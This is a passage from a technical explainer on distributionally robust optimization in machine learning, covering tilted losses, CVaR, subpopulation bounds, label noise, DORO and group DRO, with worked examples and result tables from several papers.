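as a general replacement for the average loss, with a number $t$, the tilt, that the user chooses. For positive $t$ this is the log-sum-exp value above with temperature $1/t$. A longer version of the work, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), makes the equivalence with KL-penalized DRO explicit and identifies it as a case of the Donsker-Varadhan formula from probability theory. The objective is older than either paper. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies its population version with the entropic risk, which goes back to work by Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1972.

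As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the average, and as $t$ goes to infinity it approaches the maximum. On the five losses it is 1.00 at $t = 0$, 1.33 at $t = 0.25$, 2.48 at $t = 1$ and 4.0 in the limit. For generalized linear models, a class that includes linear and logistic regression, Li, Beirami and colleagues prove that raising a positive $t$ never increases the trained model's maximum loss and never decreases its average loss. A large $t$ makes optimization harder, because the curvature of the objective can grow in proportion to $t$.

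For small $t$ the tilted loss is approximately $\bar\ell + \tfrac{t}{2}\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$, so this form of DRO also penalizes variance. It adds a multiple of the variance, whereas a chi-square ball with a fixed radius adds a multiple of the standard deviation. For the five losses at $t = 0.1$, the approximation gives 1.113 and the exact value is 1.121. At $t = 1$ the approximation gives 2.13 and the exact value is 2.48, because the single large loss raises the tilted loss by much more than the variance term accounts for.

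Tilted ERM also allows negative $t$, where it differs from DRO. The weights are still proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$, but now they fall as the loss rises. At $t = -1$, the last of the five examples has a weight of only 0.006. The maximum over distributions becomes a minimum, with the KL penalty added instead of subtracted. Kuhn and colleagues connect this optimistic counterpart of DRO with robust statistics.

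Li, Beirami and colleagues tested a negative tilt on a regression task, predicting the biological activity of chemical compounds, after replacing a share of the training targets with random numbers. With 40% of the targets replaced, ERM had a root mean square error of 2.83 on clean test data, and tilted ERM with $t = -2$ had 1.10. Training on the clean examples alone gave 1.07. With 80% replaced, the errors were 4.74, 1.68 and 1.04 respectively. The corruption was random, so the experiment provides no evidence about deliberately placed outliers.

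In that task a high loss was usually a sign of a bad target, so a positive tilt would have concentrated training on the corrupted examples. In a dataset with correct labels and a neglected minority, a negative tilt would neglect the minority further. The losses alone are not enough to tell which case applies, so choosing the sign of $t$ requires knowledge of the data. When group labels are available, Li, Beirami and colleagues can use both signs at once by computing a tilted loss within each group and then tilting across the groups. A negative tilt within a group reduces the weight of its likely errors, and a positive tilt across groups raises the weight of groups with high losses.

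## What does up-weighting single examples achieve when no groups are given?

Many datasets have no group labels. For example, a company that runs a speech recognizer rarely knows its users' accents and may not know in advance which accents need attention. Weighting each example according to its loss doesn't require this knowledge, and the resulting worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss of every subpopulation above a chosen size. However, as with the sign of the tilt, the loss alone doesn't show whether an example comes from a neglected minority or is mislabeled.

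### A bound for every large subpopulation

Suppose a subpopulation makes up a share $a$ of the distribution $P$. Write $P_G$ for the distribution of its examples and $P_{\text{rest}}$ for that of all the others, so that

$$P = a\,P_G + (1-a)\,P_{\text{rest}}.$$

The last term is never negative, so $a\,P_G$ cannot exceed $P$ anywhere, and the density ratio of $P_G$ to $P$ is at most $1/a$. If $\alpha \le a$, the ratio is also at most $1/\alpha$, which is the only limit that CVaR places on the adversary. $P_G$ therefore lies in CVaR's uncertainty set, and its expected loss cannot exceed the maximum over that set:

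$$\mathbb{E}_{P_G}\,\ell(\theta; Z) \ \le \ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta).$$

The proof depends only on the subpopulation's size, so it covers speakers of a particular dialect, owners of a particular phone, and groups that nobody has thought of. No smaller bound would hold for all of them, because the share $\alpha$ of the population with the highest loss is itself such a subpopulation.

A group with a share $a$ below $\alpha$ gets a weaker guarantee. The adversary can multiply the weight of each of its examples by $1/\alpha$, which gives the group a total weight of $a/\alpha$. If losses are never negative, the group's average loss is at most $\alpha/a$ times the CVaR, so a group with a share of $\alpha/2$ may have an average loss of up to twice the CVaR.

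A chi-square ball gives the same protection if it contains CVaR's uncertainty set. Density ratios between 0 and $1/\alpha$ with a mean of 1 satisfy $\mathbb{E}\,r^2 \le 1/\alpha$, so their chi-square divergence is at most $1/\alpha - 1$, and a ball of that radius is large enough. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the radius is 9. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) states a similar bound with the radius $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 81 for the same $\alpha$. This radius is larger than necessary for groups below half of the population and too small for groups above half. For example, a group with a share of 80% needs a radius of 0.25, but the formula gives 0.0625. The formula's radius is always large enough if $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest of several non-overlapping groups, since that share is never more than half.

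Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the bound is tight when everyone within a group has about the same loss, and loose when a group with a low average has a tail of very high losses. Suppose every example in a group with 10% of the data has a loss of 0.8. In the group with the other 90%, one ninth of the examples have a loss of 2.0 and the rest have a loss of 0.1. The group averages are 0.8 and 0.31, so the smaller group is worse off. Yet CVaR at 10% is 2.0, and all of its weight goes to the high-loss examples in the larger group.

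### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were interested in what happens when an operator keeps retraining a model on data from its own users. People whom the model serves badly tend to leave, their group then supplies less data, and the next model serves the group worse. They describe the expected number of users in group $k$ by

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k,$$

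where $R_k$ is the group's expected loss in round $t$, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The operator observes neither the groups nor any of these quantities separately.

Even a fair starting point can be unstable. In one of their examples, half the users are at $-1$ and half at $1$, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss is $(\theta - z)^2$. ERM chooses the mean, 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the mean moves toward it, so its loss falls, the other group's loss rises, and the larger group keeps more of its users. If the fraction who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, each round multiplies a small difference in size by $3/e$, or about 1.10, even though both groups receive the same number of newcomers. The absolute loss $|\theta - z|$ is worse, because ERM jumps all the way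 to the larger group as soon as the sizes differ, and no retention function can stabilize the equal split.

DRO counteracts this by limiting the highest group loss in each round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if the worst-case loss stays below a threshold, and every group has a large enough share of the newcomers, no group's share falls below the minimum the operator chose. The threshold depends on the retention function and the newcomers' shares, so the condition is hard to verify in practice, as they acknowledge.

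One simulation has two groups of points in a plane. One linear boundary classifies both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone classifies only half of the other correctly. Both groups start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 per round, and users leave in proportion to the error rate. Under ERM, the accuracy of whichever group had become the minority collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while under DRO it stayed at about 80%. In another test with unequal groups, DRO kept the minority's accuracy at 75% even when the minority made up only 1% of the data.

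The second experiment involved people and used a corpus of 366,361 tweets, which an earlier study had divided by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple autocomplete models, which predict each word from the one before it, with ERM and with DRO on five mixtures of the dialects. They asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to retype ten tweets each with the help of one of the models, and to say how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to estimate retention at each mixture and simulate the following rounds. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the majority.

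In this experiment, workers stood in for the dialect groups by typing their tweets, and the feedback over time was calculated, not observed in real users leaving a service. Unexpectedly, the minority ended up more satisfied than the majority under DRO. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss did not closely measure what they wanted. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the examples DRO emphasizes may not come from the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

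### The worst-case error rate

What matters for a deployed classifier is usually its error rate, the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Hu and colleagues proved that, under this loss, f-divergence DRO ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error rate does.

Let a classifier have error rate $p$. All of its errors have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by treating them differently. By the convexity of $f$, replacing unequal density ratios on the errors with their average keeps the weighted loss the same and never raises the divergence. The same applies to the correct predictions. The adversary therefore needs only one ratio for all errors and another for all correct predictions, and its problem is to raise the errors' total weight from $p$ to some $t$. This costs a divergence of

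$$c(p, t) = p\, f\!\left(\frac{t}{p}\right) + (1-p)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-t}{1-p}\right).$$

The divergence needed to raise the error rate from $p$ to $t$ depends on the classifier only through $p$, not on which examples it gets wrong. It is convex in $p$ and zero at $p = t$, so it falls as $p$ rises toward $t$. An adversary who starts from a higher error rate can therefore reach any given $t$ with less divergence and can go further before reaching the limit. As a result, the worst-case error rate rises with the ordinary one until it reaches 100%, where it stays for all worse classifiers. This is Hu and colleagues' Theorem 1.

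For chi-square divergence with radius $\rho$, a classifier with error rate $p$ has a worst-case error rate of $p + \sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$, capped at 100%. Suppose one classifier is wrong on all of a minority that makes up 10% of the data and right on everyone else, while another is wrong on 11% of every group. At a radius of 0.5, their worst-case error rates are 31% and 33%, so the first classifier scores better even though it fails the entire minority. CVaR at 10% gives both a worst-case error rate of 100%, because each makes enough errors to fill the worst tenth. The subpopulation bound holds in each case but gives no reason to choose the second classifier. Selecting a model or training setting by its worst-case error rate therefore leads to the same choice as selecting by the ordinary error rate, except where several candidates tie at 100%.

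### Training with a smooth loss

Training normally uses a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, such as the negative log-probability. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it, because two classifiers with the same error rate can differ in how confident their mistakes are. Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues deals with this case under strong assumptions. The learner may choose any measurable function and knows the training distribution exactly, $f$ is differentiable, and the loss is one of a broad class of standard classification losses. The resulting classifier then makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier of the training distribution, the one that predicts the most probable label for every input and so has the lowest possible error rate there. (For KL divergence this holds for every solution. For other divergences, some solutions may differ on inputs to which the adversary gives no weight.)

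The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an input has label A in 70% of cases and label B in 30%, but the DRO classifier predicts B. The classifier is the best response to the adversary's weights, so those weights must make B more common than A, which requires a higher density ratio on B. But a classifier that predicts B has a lower loss on B than on A, and a worst-case adversary never gives the lower loss the higher ratio. The adversary can therefore push the reweighted shares toward 50-50 and make the classifier less confident, but it cannot reverse the prediction.

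Theorem 3 is the steeper-loss result from the previous section, which also holds for networks trained on finite data. The adversary's weights depend only on the losses, so they define a function $h(\ell)$ that never decreases as the loss grows. The slope of the new loss is the slope of the original multiplied by $h(\ell)$. If the original loss is convex and suitable for binary classification, the steeper loss is too, as long as the adversary gives positive weight to an example on the decision boundary. KL weights always meet this condition. Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO, like ERM, is a way to find the best classifier for the training distribution, but that its steeper loss makes it more sensitive to outliers.

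Theorem 2 applies only to a learner that can choose the best prediction at each input separately. A linear classifier, or any other model too limited to do so, must accept more error on some inputs to reduce it on others, and changing the loss can change which inputs those are. Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation is an example, since no linear boundary is best for both groups. Theorem 3 does cover such models, but it guarantees only that the two objectives share a stationary point, not that ERM with the original loss would have reached the same model. The steeper loss also depends on the weights at the solution, so it is not known before training.

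Theorem 1 has no bearing on the loss itself, which is often the quantity of interest in regression or text prediction. Hu and colleagues accept that DRO can make a regression model more robust when training and testing use the same loss, though they warn of extreme sensitivity to outliers. Their theorems also concern an adversary who can weight each example separately, and do not hold for the alternative that Hu and colleagues propose, in which the adversary can only change the shares of known categories.

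Hu and colleagues tested linear models on eight classification datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5. Theorem 2 does not cover linear models, but DRO still did poorly. Its ordinary test error was higher than ERM's on all eight datasets, for example 30.8% against 25.2% on a set of satellite images. Under the worst change in class proportions, its error was higher than ERM's on five datasets, lower on two and equal on one. DRO did best on the worst-case smooth loss, so the training had worked, but that success did not carry over to the error rate.

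### Wrong labels also have high losses

A model that has learned the general pattern in its data has a high loss on mislabeled examples, and the loss grows with the model's confidence. Suppose a binary classifier gives the true label a probability of 95% on every input, and 5% of the recorded labels are wrong. A correctly labeled example then has a loss of 0.05 and a mislabeled one a loss of 3.0. At temperature 1, KL weights are inversely proportional to the probability of the recorded label, so each mislabeled example gets 19 times the weight of a correct one, and the mislabeled examples together get half of the total weight. If the classifier's confidence rises to 99%, they get 84%. CVaR at 5% would train only on the mislabeled examples. They count as a subpopulation like any other under the subpopulation bound, so DRO tries to lower their loss too.

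In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. CVaR and chi-square DRO both reached lower test accuracy than ERM, on average and for the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next. The DRO loss still declined steadily on training and test data, so poor optimization did not cause these problems.

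The researchers then trained a model by ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, both forms of DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned dataset, ERM performed almost as well as before, but both forms of DRO did much worse. The label flips are the more convincing evidence because the flipped labels are known to be wrong. Removing the highest-loss examples may also remove correctly labeled people who are merely hard to predict, which would make the task easier for any method.

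### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues propose DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) as the remedy. It assumes that a share $\epsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution and the rest from the clean distribution $P$. It treats the examples with the highest loss as the outliers, which is the most favorable assumption. At each training step, the algorithm sorts the losses in a small batch, discards the top share $\epsilon$, computes the CVaR or chi-square objective on the rest, and takes a gradient step. With the five losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0, discarding the top fifth lowers CVaR at 40% from 2.2 to 0.36.

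If the squared loss has a bounded mean, the CVaR of the exact DORO solution on clean data exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$. A matching example shows that no learner can guarantee a better rate under that assumption. Zhai and colleagues also extend the subpopulation bound to contaminated data. If $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss and every group has a share of at least $\alpha$, the worst-group loss on clean data is at most

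$$\max\left\{\, 3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}, \ \ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}} \,\right\},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ is the DORO objective. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, the second term is 3.0. For a loss that is a negative log-probability, this corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of 5%, so the theorem promises little for small groups even when only 1% of the data is bad.

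The experiments used COMPAS, CelebA (photographs of faces, with hair color as the label) and CivilComments (online comments that may be toxic). The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
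| Chi-square | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

DORO had a higher mean than plain DRO in all six comparisons, though the intervals overlap in three. On CelebA, even plain DRO raised worst-group accuracy by more than 12 points over ERM, but average accuracy fell from 95% to about 83%. Training remained unstable. With CVaR, worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied across passes over the data with a standard deviation of 21 points, and DORO reduced this only to 17, compared with 9 for ERM.

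The best settings do not fit the theory well. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so the subpopulation bound requires $\alpha = 0.008$, but DORO performed best at $\alpha = 0.25$. At that level the guarantee for the smallest group is about 31 times weaker. The best $\epsilon$ was 0.005, and worst-group accuracy fell at larger values. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise. Another possible reason is that discarding more examples removes members of small groups. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, a value they used in several tests, DORO discards more examples than the smallest group contains.

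*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO for having no guarantee of convergence and for using a rule for discarding data that can fail even at estimating a mean when there are outliers. DORO discards the examples with the highest loss under the current model, so it may discard good data instead of outliers if the model starts near the outliers. The paper also finds that DORO's theory can give slower error rates than established methods of robust statistics when there is little distribution shift.

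### Noise within the minority

Wrong labels can be concentrated in a minority group. If the group makes up 5% of the data and a fifth of its labels are wrong, those errors make up only 1% of all labels, and the dataset looks clean overall. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, study both this concentrated noise and noise at the same rate in every group. They criticize DRO as well as methods that train a preliminary model and then give more weight to the examples it got wrong. All of these methods assume that a high loss is informative, so they also select mislabeled examples. An earlier remedy corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbors. Jo and colleagues report that this helps less when noise affects the whole training process, and less still when the noise is concentrated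 in minority groups, where many of the neighbors are also mislabeled.

The paper's own method, POTER, chooses weights using optimal transport instead of losses. It starts from a small validation set with clean labels and group labels, and uses it to build a reference distribution that gives minority groups a large share. It then finds the minimum-cost way to transport the training data onto this reference, measuring distance in the feature space of a pretrained network and allowing moves only between examples with the same label. The solution assigns each training example $i$ a number $f_i$ that measures how much the transport cost would rise if the example had more weight. POTER then trains the model in a single run of weighted ERM, with weights proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$. A photograph of a landbird labeled "waterbird" tends to lie far from the reference waterbirds and so gets a low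 weight, whatever its loss. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods under both kinds of noise, but POTER needs group labels for the validation set, which CVaR and chi-square DRO do not.

### An adversary that must follow patterns

Another way to limit an adversary that has too much freedom is to have a model choose the weights. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) used a neural network that generates text as the adversary, and suggested modeling the density ratio directly as a next step. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) did so in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*. Their adversary is a second network, with parameters $\psi$, that takes an input and its label and returns a score. Within each batch, the weights follow the KL formula, with this score in place of $\ell_i/\tau$. The adversary updates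 $\psi$ to raise the weighted loss minus a KL penalty, while the classifier updates $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss, and both take one gradient step at a time. To raise the weight of one example, the network generally has to raise it for similar examples too, so it can learn to emphasize a whole dialect more easily than scattered labeling mistakes.

The proof of Theorem 1 also fails under this restriction, because it needs an adversary that can give every error the same high ratio. In the earlier example, one classifier fails an entire minority, which is a pattern the network can learn. If the other classifier's errors are scattered at random, the network has no such pattern to learn, so that classifier can now have the lower worst-case error rate.

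Michel and colleagues tested the method on two text datasets and two image datasets. BiasedSST contains film reviews in which the added word "So," agrees with the sentiment label in about 95% of the examples, and FDCL18 contains tweets with labels such as "abusive" and "hateful". Waterbirds contains images of birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the species. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with DRO using known groups in the last row for comparison.

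| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 19.6 | 68.3 | 40.3 |
| Chi-square | 4.7 | 15.7 | 68.5 | 41.8 |
| CVaR | 24.4 | 11.2 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| KL | 28.1 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
| Adversary network | 50.7 | 53.5 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| DRO with known groups | 67.7 | 55.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

On tweets, the adversary network nearly matched the method that used group labels. On CelebA it remained 33 points below that method, and on Waterbirds its advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between runs. Average accuracy fell on three of the four datasets, for example from 95.1% to 86.6% on BiasedSST.

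To test whether label noise explains the advantage, Michel and colleagues replaced some of the labels in BiasedSST with random ones. When they replaced 10% of the labels, the average accuracy of the unrestricted methods dropped by about 20 points, from 85% to 65%, while the adversary network's dropped by about 5 points. When they replaced 50%, all methods performed at chance.

A large enough adversary could in principle learn the loss of every example and reproduce the unrestricted KL weights, since the score that maximizes the penalized objective is $\ell_i/\tau$. Michel and colleagues suggest that training both networks at the same pace prevents this. When they let the adversary take several steps for each classifier step in a small artificial problem, worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, and it fell more for larger adversaries. The method's success therefore appears to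 depend partly on the adversary not reaching the worst case, and not only on the uncertainty set. Training the adversary also takes considerable extra computation.

The two sets of experiments gave different results for unrestricted DRO. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues found CVaR 12 points better than ERM, while Michel and colleagues found it 4 points worse. The two studies used different networks, groups and methods of choosing the final model. Zhai and colleagues kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and reported finding no satisfactory way to choose without such labels. Michel and colleagues chose without group labels, by testing each saved classifier against all the adversaries saved during training. Only Michel and colleagues' procedure can be used when the groups are unknown, and with it CVaR had lower worst-group accuracy than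 ERM on three of the four datasets.

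## How does a worst-case mixture of groups become the worst-group loss?

When the training data come with group labels, the designer can require the adversary to give every example in a group the same density ratio. The adversary can then make whole groups more common or rarer, but it can't favor the high-loss examples within a group. If it may choose any mixture of the groups, it does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest average loss, and the DRO objective becomes that group's average loss.

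### From mixtures to a maximum

Suppose there are $m$ groups, and write $L_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\,\ell(\theta; Z)$ for the expected loss in group $g$. A mixture with weights $q_1, \dots, q_m$ first draws a group, choosing $g$ with probability $q_g$, and then draws an example from $P_g$. Its expected loss is therefore

$$\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

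For a given model this is a weighted average of $m$ fixed numbers. It can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when that group has all the weight. DRO over all mixtures therefore solves

$$\min_\theta \ \max_g \ L_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, call this group DRO. They get the maximum from linear programming, where a linear function reaches its highest value at a corner of the allowed set. The corners of the set of mixtures are the single groups. (If two groups tie for the highest loss, any mixture of those two is also a worst case.)

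In the two-model example, model B has the lower loss whenever group 2 makes up more than about 15% of the mixture. Below that share, model A is better by at most 0.2, whereas model B is better by 1.1 when the mixture is entirely group 2. Group DRO compares the two models only at their worst mixture, which for both is group 2 alone, so it selects model B.

The groups' shares of the training data do not appear in the objective. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, yet the average loss on those 56 counts as much as the average loss on any larger group. An average over so few images is also a rough estimate of $L_g$.

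Grouping also changes which examples receive extra weight. CVaR can put all its weight on a few very high losses in a large group that does well on average, whereas group DRO puts it on the group with the highest average loss. A few mislabeled examples therefore have less effect under group DRO, because they cannot gain weight unless their whole group does. But if one group has many more wrong labels than the others, its average loss rises and it can still receive the weight.

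### Keeping the weight on several groups

Someone who expects the shares to change, but not so far that one group makes up all the data, can allow only some of the mixtures. Write $p_g$ for group $g$'s share of the training data. The density ratio in that group is $q_g/p_g$, and an f-divergence budget becomes

$$\sum_g p_g\, f\!\left(\frac{q_g}{p_g}\right) \le \rho.$$

This is the earlier problem with groups in place of examples, so the solutions have the same form. For KL divergence, $q_g$ is proportional to $p_g\, e^{L_g/\tau}$. For chi-square divergence, the ratio $q_g/p_g$ is linear in the group's loss, as long as this gives no group a negative weight.

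A cap works as well. If $q_g$ may not exceed $p_g/\alpha$, the adversary fills up the group with the highest loss first, then the next, until the weights sum to 1. Sagawa and colleagues write down an objective of this form,

$$\min_\beta \Big\{ \beta + \frac1\alpha \sum_g p_g \max(L_g - \beta,\, 0) \Big\},$$

which is the CVaR formula with group losses in place of example losses. If every group has a share of at least $\alpha$, the cap never binds, and the value is again the worst-group loss.

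Take three groups with 70%, 20% and 10% of the data and average losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0.

| Uncertainty set | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training shares only | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.36 |
| Chi-square, radius 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.63 |
| KL, radius 0.5 | 28% | 27% | 45% | 0.67 |
| Cap with $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| All mixtures | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

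The two radii are comparable because the KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence when the ratios are near 1. Both adversaries take the same amount of weight from group 1, but the KL adversary gives more of it to group 3. Hu and colleagues explain that chi-square's quadratic penalty makes it harder than KL does to put a large weight on a few small groups. They suggest choosing the divergence based on how concentrated one expects the shift to be.

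Putting all the weight on group 3 requires a chi-square radius of 9, as in the two-model example, or a KL radius of $\log 10$, about 2.3. A KL radius of 0.5 can raise a 10% group to at most about half of the data.

### Average risk plus spread across groups

Hu and colleagues proposed the version with a budget in 2018 because they had found that example-level DRO ranks classifiers by their ordinary error rate. They assume that the data are generated by drawing a category and then an example from it, and that only the category frequencies change between training and use. They call the categories latent, but the user has to supply them by sorting the training data into groups.

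With a chi-square budget that is not too large, their objective splits into two parts:

$$\bar L(\theta) + \sqrt{\rho}\, \sqrt{\sum_g p_g \big(L_g(\theta) - \bar L(\theta)\big)^2}, \qquad \bar L(\theta) = \sum_g p_g L_g(\theta).$$

The first part is the average loss without any shift. The second is the standard deviation of the group losses, which measures how sensitive the model is to changes in the groups' shares. Differences between examples in the same group do not add to it. Because cross-validation can estimate both parts, Hu and colleagues recommend adjusting $\rho$ until the trade-off between them is acceptable.

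The split shows why their negative result no longer holds. At a chi-square radius of 0.5, example-level DRO preferred a classifier that fails on an entire 10% minority to one that is wrong on 11% of every group. When DRO reweights groups instead of examples, the first classifier's error rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, and its worst case is still 31%. The second classifier has the same error rate in every group, so its error stays at 11% however the group shares change.

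For linear models trained on the worst-case objective, Hu and colleagues prove that the parameters learned from $n$ examples approach the ideal ones at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, slower than the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound on the error therefore takes 16 times the data instead of four times. They add that a proof for one particular divergence might recover the usual rate.

Hu and colleagues included grouped DRO in the previous section's experiments, with the same models and KL radius. In eight tests the groups were the class labels. In four others they merged classes into broader ones and used the original classes as groups. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, for example, the task was to tell odd from even, and each digit was a group. The table gives error rates in percent for some of the tests. "Worst case" is the highest error rate that any change in group shares within the radius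 can produce. It is lower than the worst group's error rate unless that group can take all the weight or the groups have equal error rates.

| Data and groups | Ordinary: ERM | Ordinary: example-level | Ordinary: grouped | Worst case: ERM | Worst case: example-level | Worst case: grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter, classes | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
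| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Satimage, subclasses | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| Letter, subclasses | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| MNIST, subclasses | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

On "adult", a dataset of census records, a shift in the class shares can double ERM's error rate but barely changes grouped DRO's. Grouped DRO's ordinary error is 3.4 points higher than ERM's. Example-level DRO had almost the same results as ERM on this dataset. Grouped DRO had a lower worst-case error than ERM in eleven of the twelve tests.

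This success is partly built into the test, since Hu and colleagues used the same groups, divergence and radius for training and evaluation. They say they expected it, which makes the exception informative. On the satellite images with classes as groups, grouped DRO reduced the worst-case smooth loss from 1.41 to 1.38, but the error rate did not fall. With chi-square divergence, grouped DRO did better on the same data (32.0% against 33.7%) but slightly worse on the letter subclasses (38.9% against 38.0%). Reducing the worst-case error can also raise the ordinary error, which nearly doubled on the letter subclasses with KL while the worst case fell by 9 points.

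### What the groups protect

Grouping by class label guards against a change in how common the classes are, such as a disease becoming more frequent. Hu and colleagues also suggest grouping by the time or place of collection, reasoning that data from the same situation will probably become more or less common together. In 2019, Oren and colleagues used groups to handle shifts between data sources. These guarantees all assume that the examples within a group stay the same. Grouping by hospital guards against an increase in one hospital's patients, but not against a new scanner there.

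Sagawa and colleagues use groups to keep a model from relying on spurious correlations. They choose an attribute linked to the label in most of the training data and form one group for every combination of attribute and label. Waterbirds has four groups, from two kinds of bird and two backgrounds. In CelebA the attribute is gender and the label is hair color, and the smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 photographs. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never", so a model can do well by looking for negations. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation gives six groups. The model needs these group labels only during training.

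Defining the groups by both features matters because coarser groups can hide a complete failure. Suppose half of the birds in a dataset are waterbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. A model that uses only the background is wrong on 5% of the images. Its error rate is also 5% in every group if the groups are the two backgrounds or the two kinds of bird. If the groups are the four combinations of bird and background, its error rate is 0% in two groups and 100% in the other two.

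Dividing the data into finer groups gives a stronger guarantee. The loss of a merged group is a weighted average of the losses of its parts, so a limit on every part is also a limit on the whole. But each part has fewer examples, so its average loss is harder to estimate and the model can overfit those examples more easily.

Wrong group labels make the groups' recorded losses more similar. If 30% of the examples recorded as group 2 really come from group 1, model A's recorded loss for group 2 is about 1.08 instead of 1.5. If the labels are random, every recorded group's expected loss is the population average, and group DRO is just a noisy form of ERM.

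Sagawa and colleagues tested one kind of imperfect grouping on CelebA. They replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Together with hair color, these give 64 groups, and the blond men may be spread over as many as 32 of them. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. So a related attribute recovered most of the benefit, even among irrelevant ones. They didn't test a list with no attribute related to the one that matters.

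### A group that is hard for every model

The maximum does not distinguish a neglected group from one that has a high loss under any model. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, give the example of images from bad cameras. Group DRO then optimizes for those images alone, even when a tiny improvement on them causes a large loss everywhere else.

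Suppose the best attainable loss is 0.1 on sharp photographs and 1.2 on blurred ones, and training can produce either of these models.

| | Loss, sharp | Loss, blurred | Worst-group loss | Regret, sharp | Regret, blurred | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.15 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model D | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Group DRO selects model D, whose loss is 0.75 higher on the sharp photographs but 0.05 lower on the blurred ones. It would select model D even if the model's loss on the sharp photographs were 1.2, because the objective depends only on the highest group loss.

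The remedy is to subtract a calibration term $c_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

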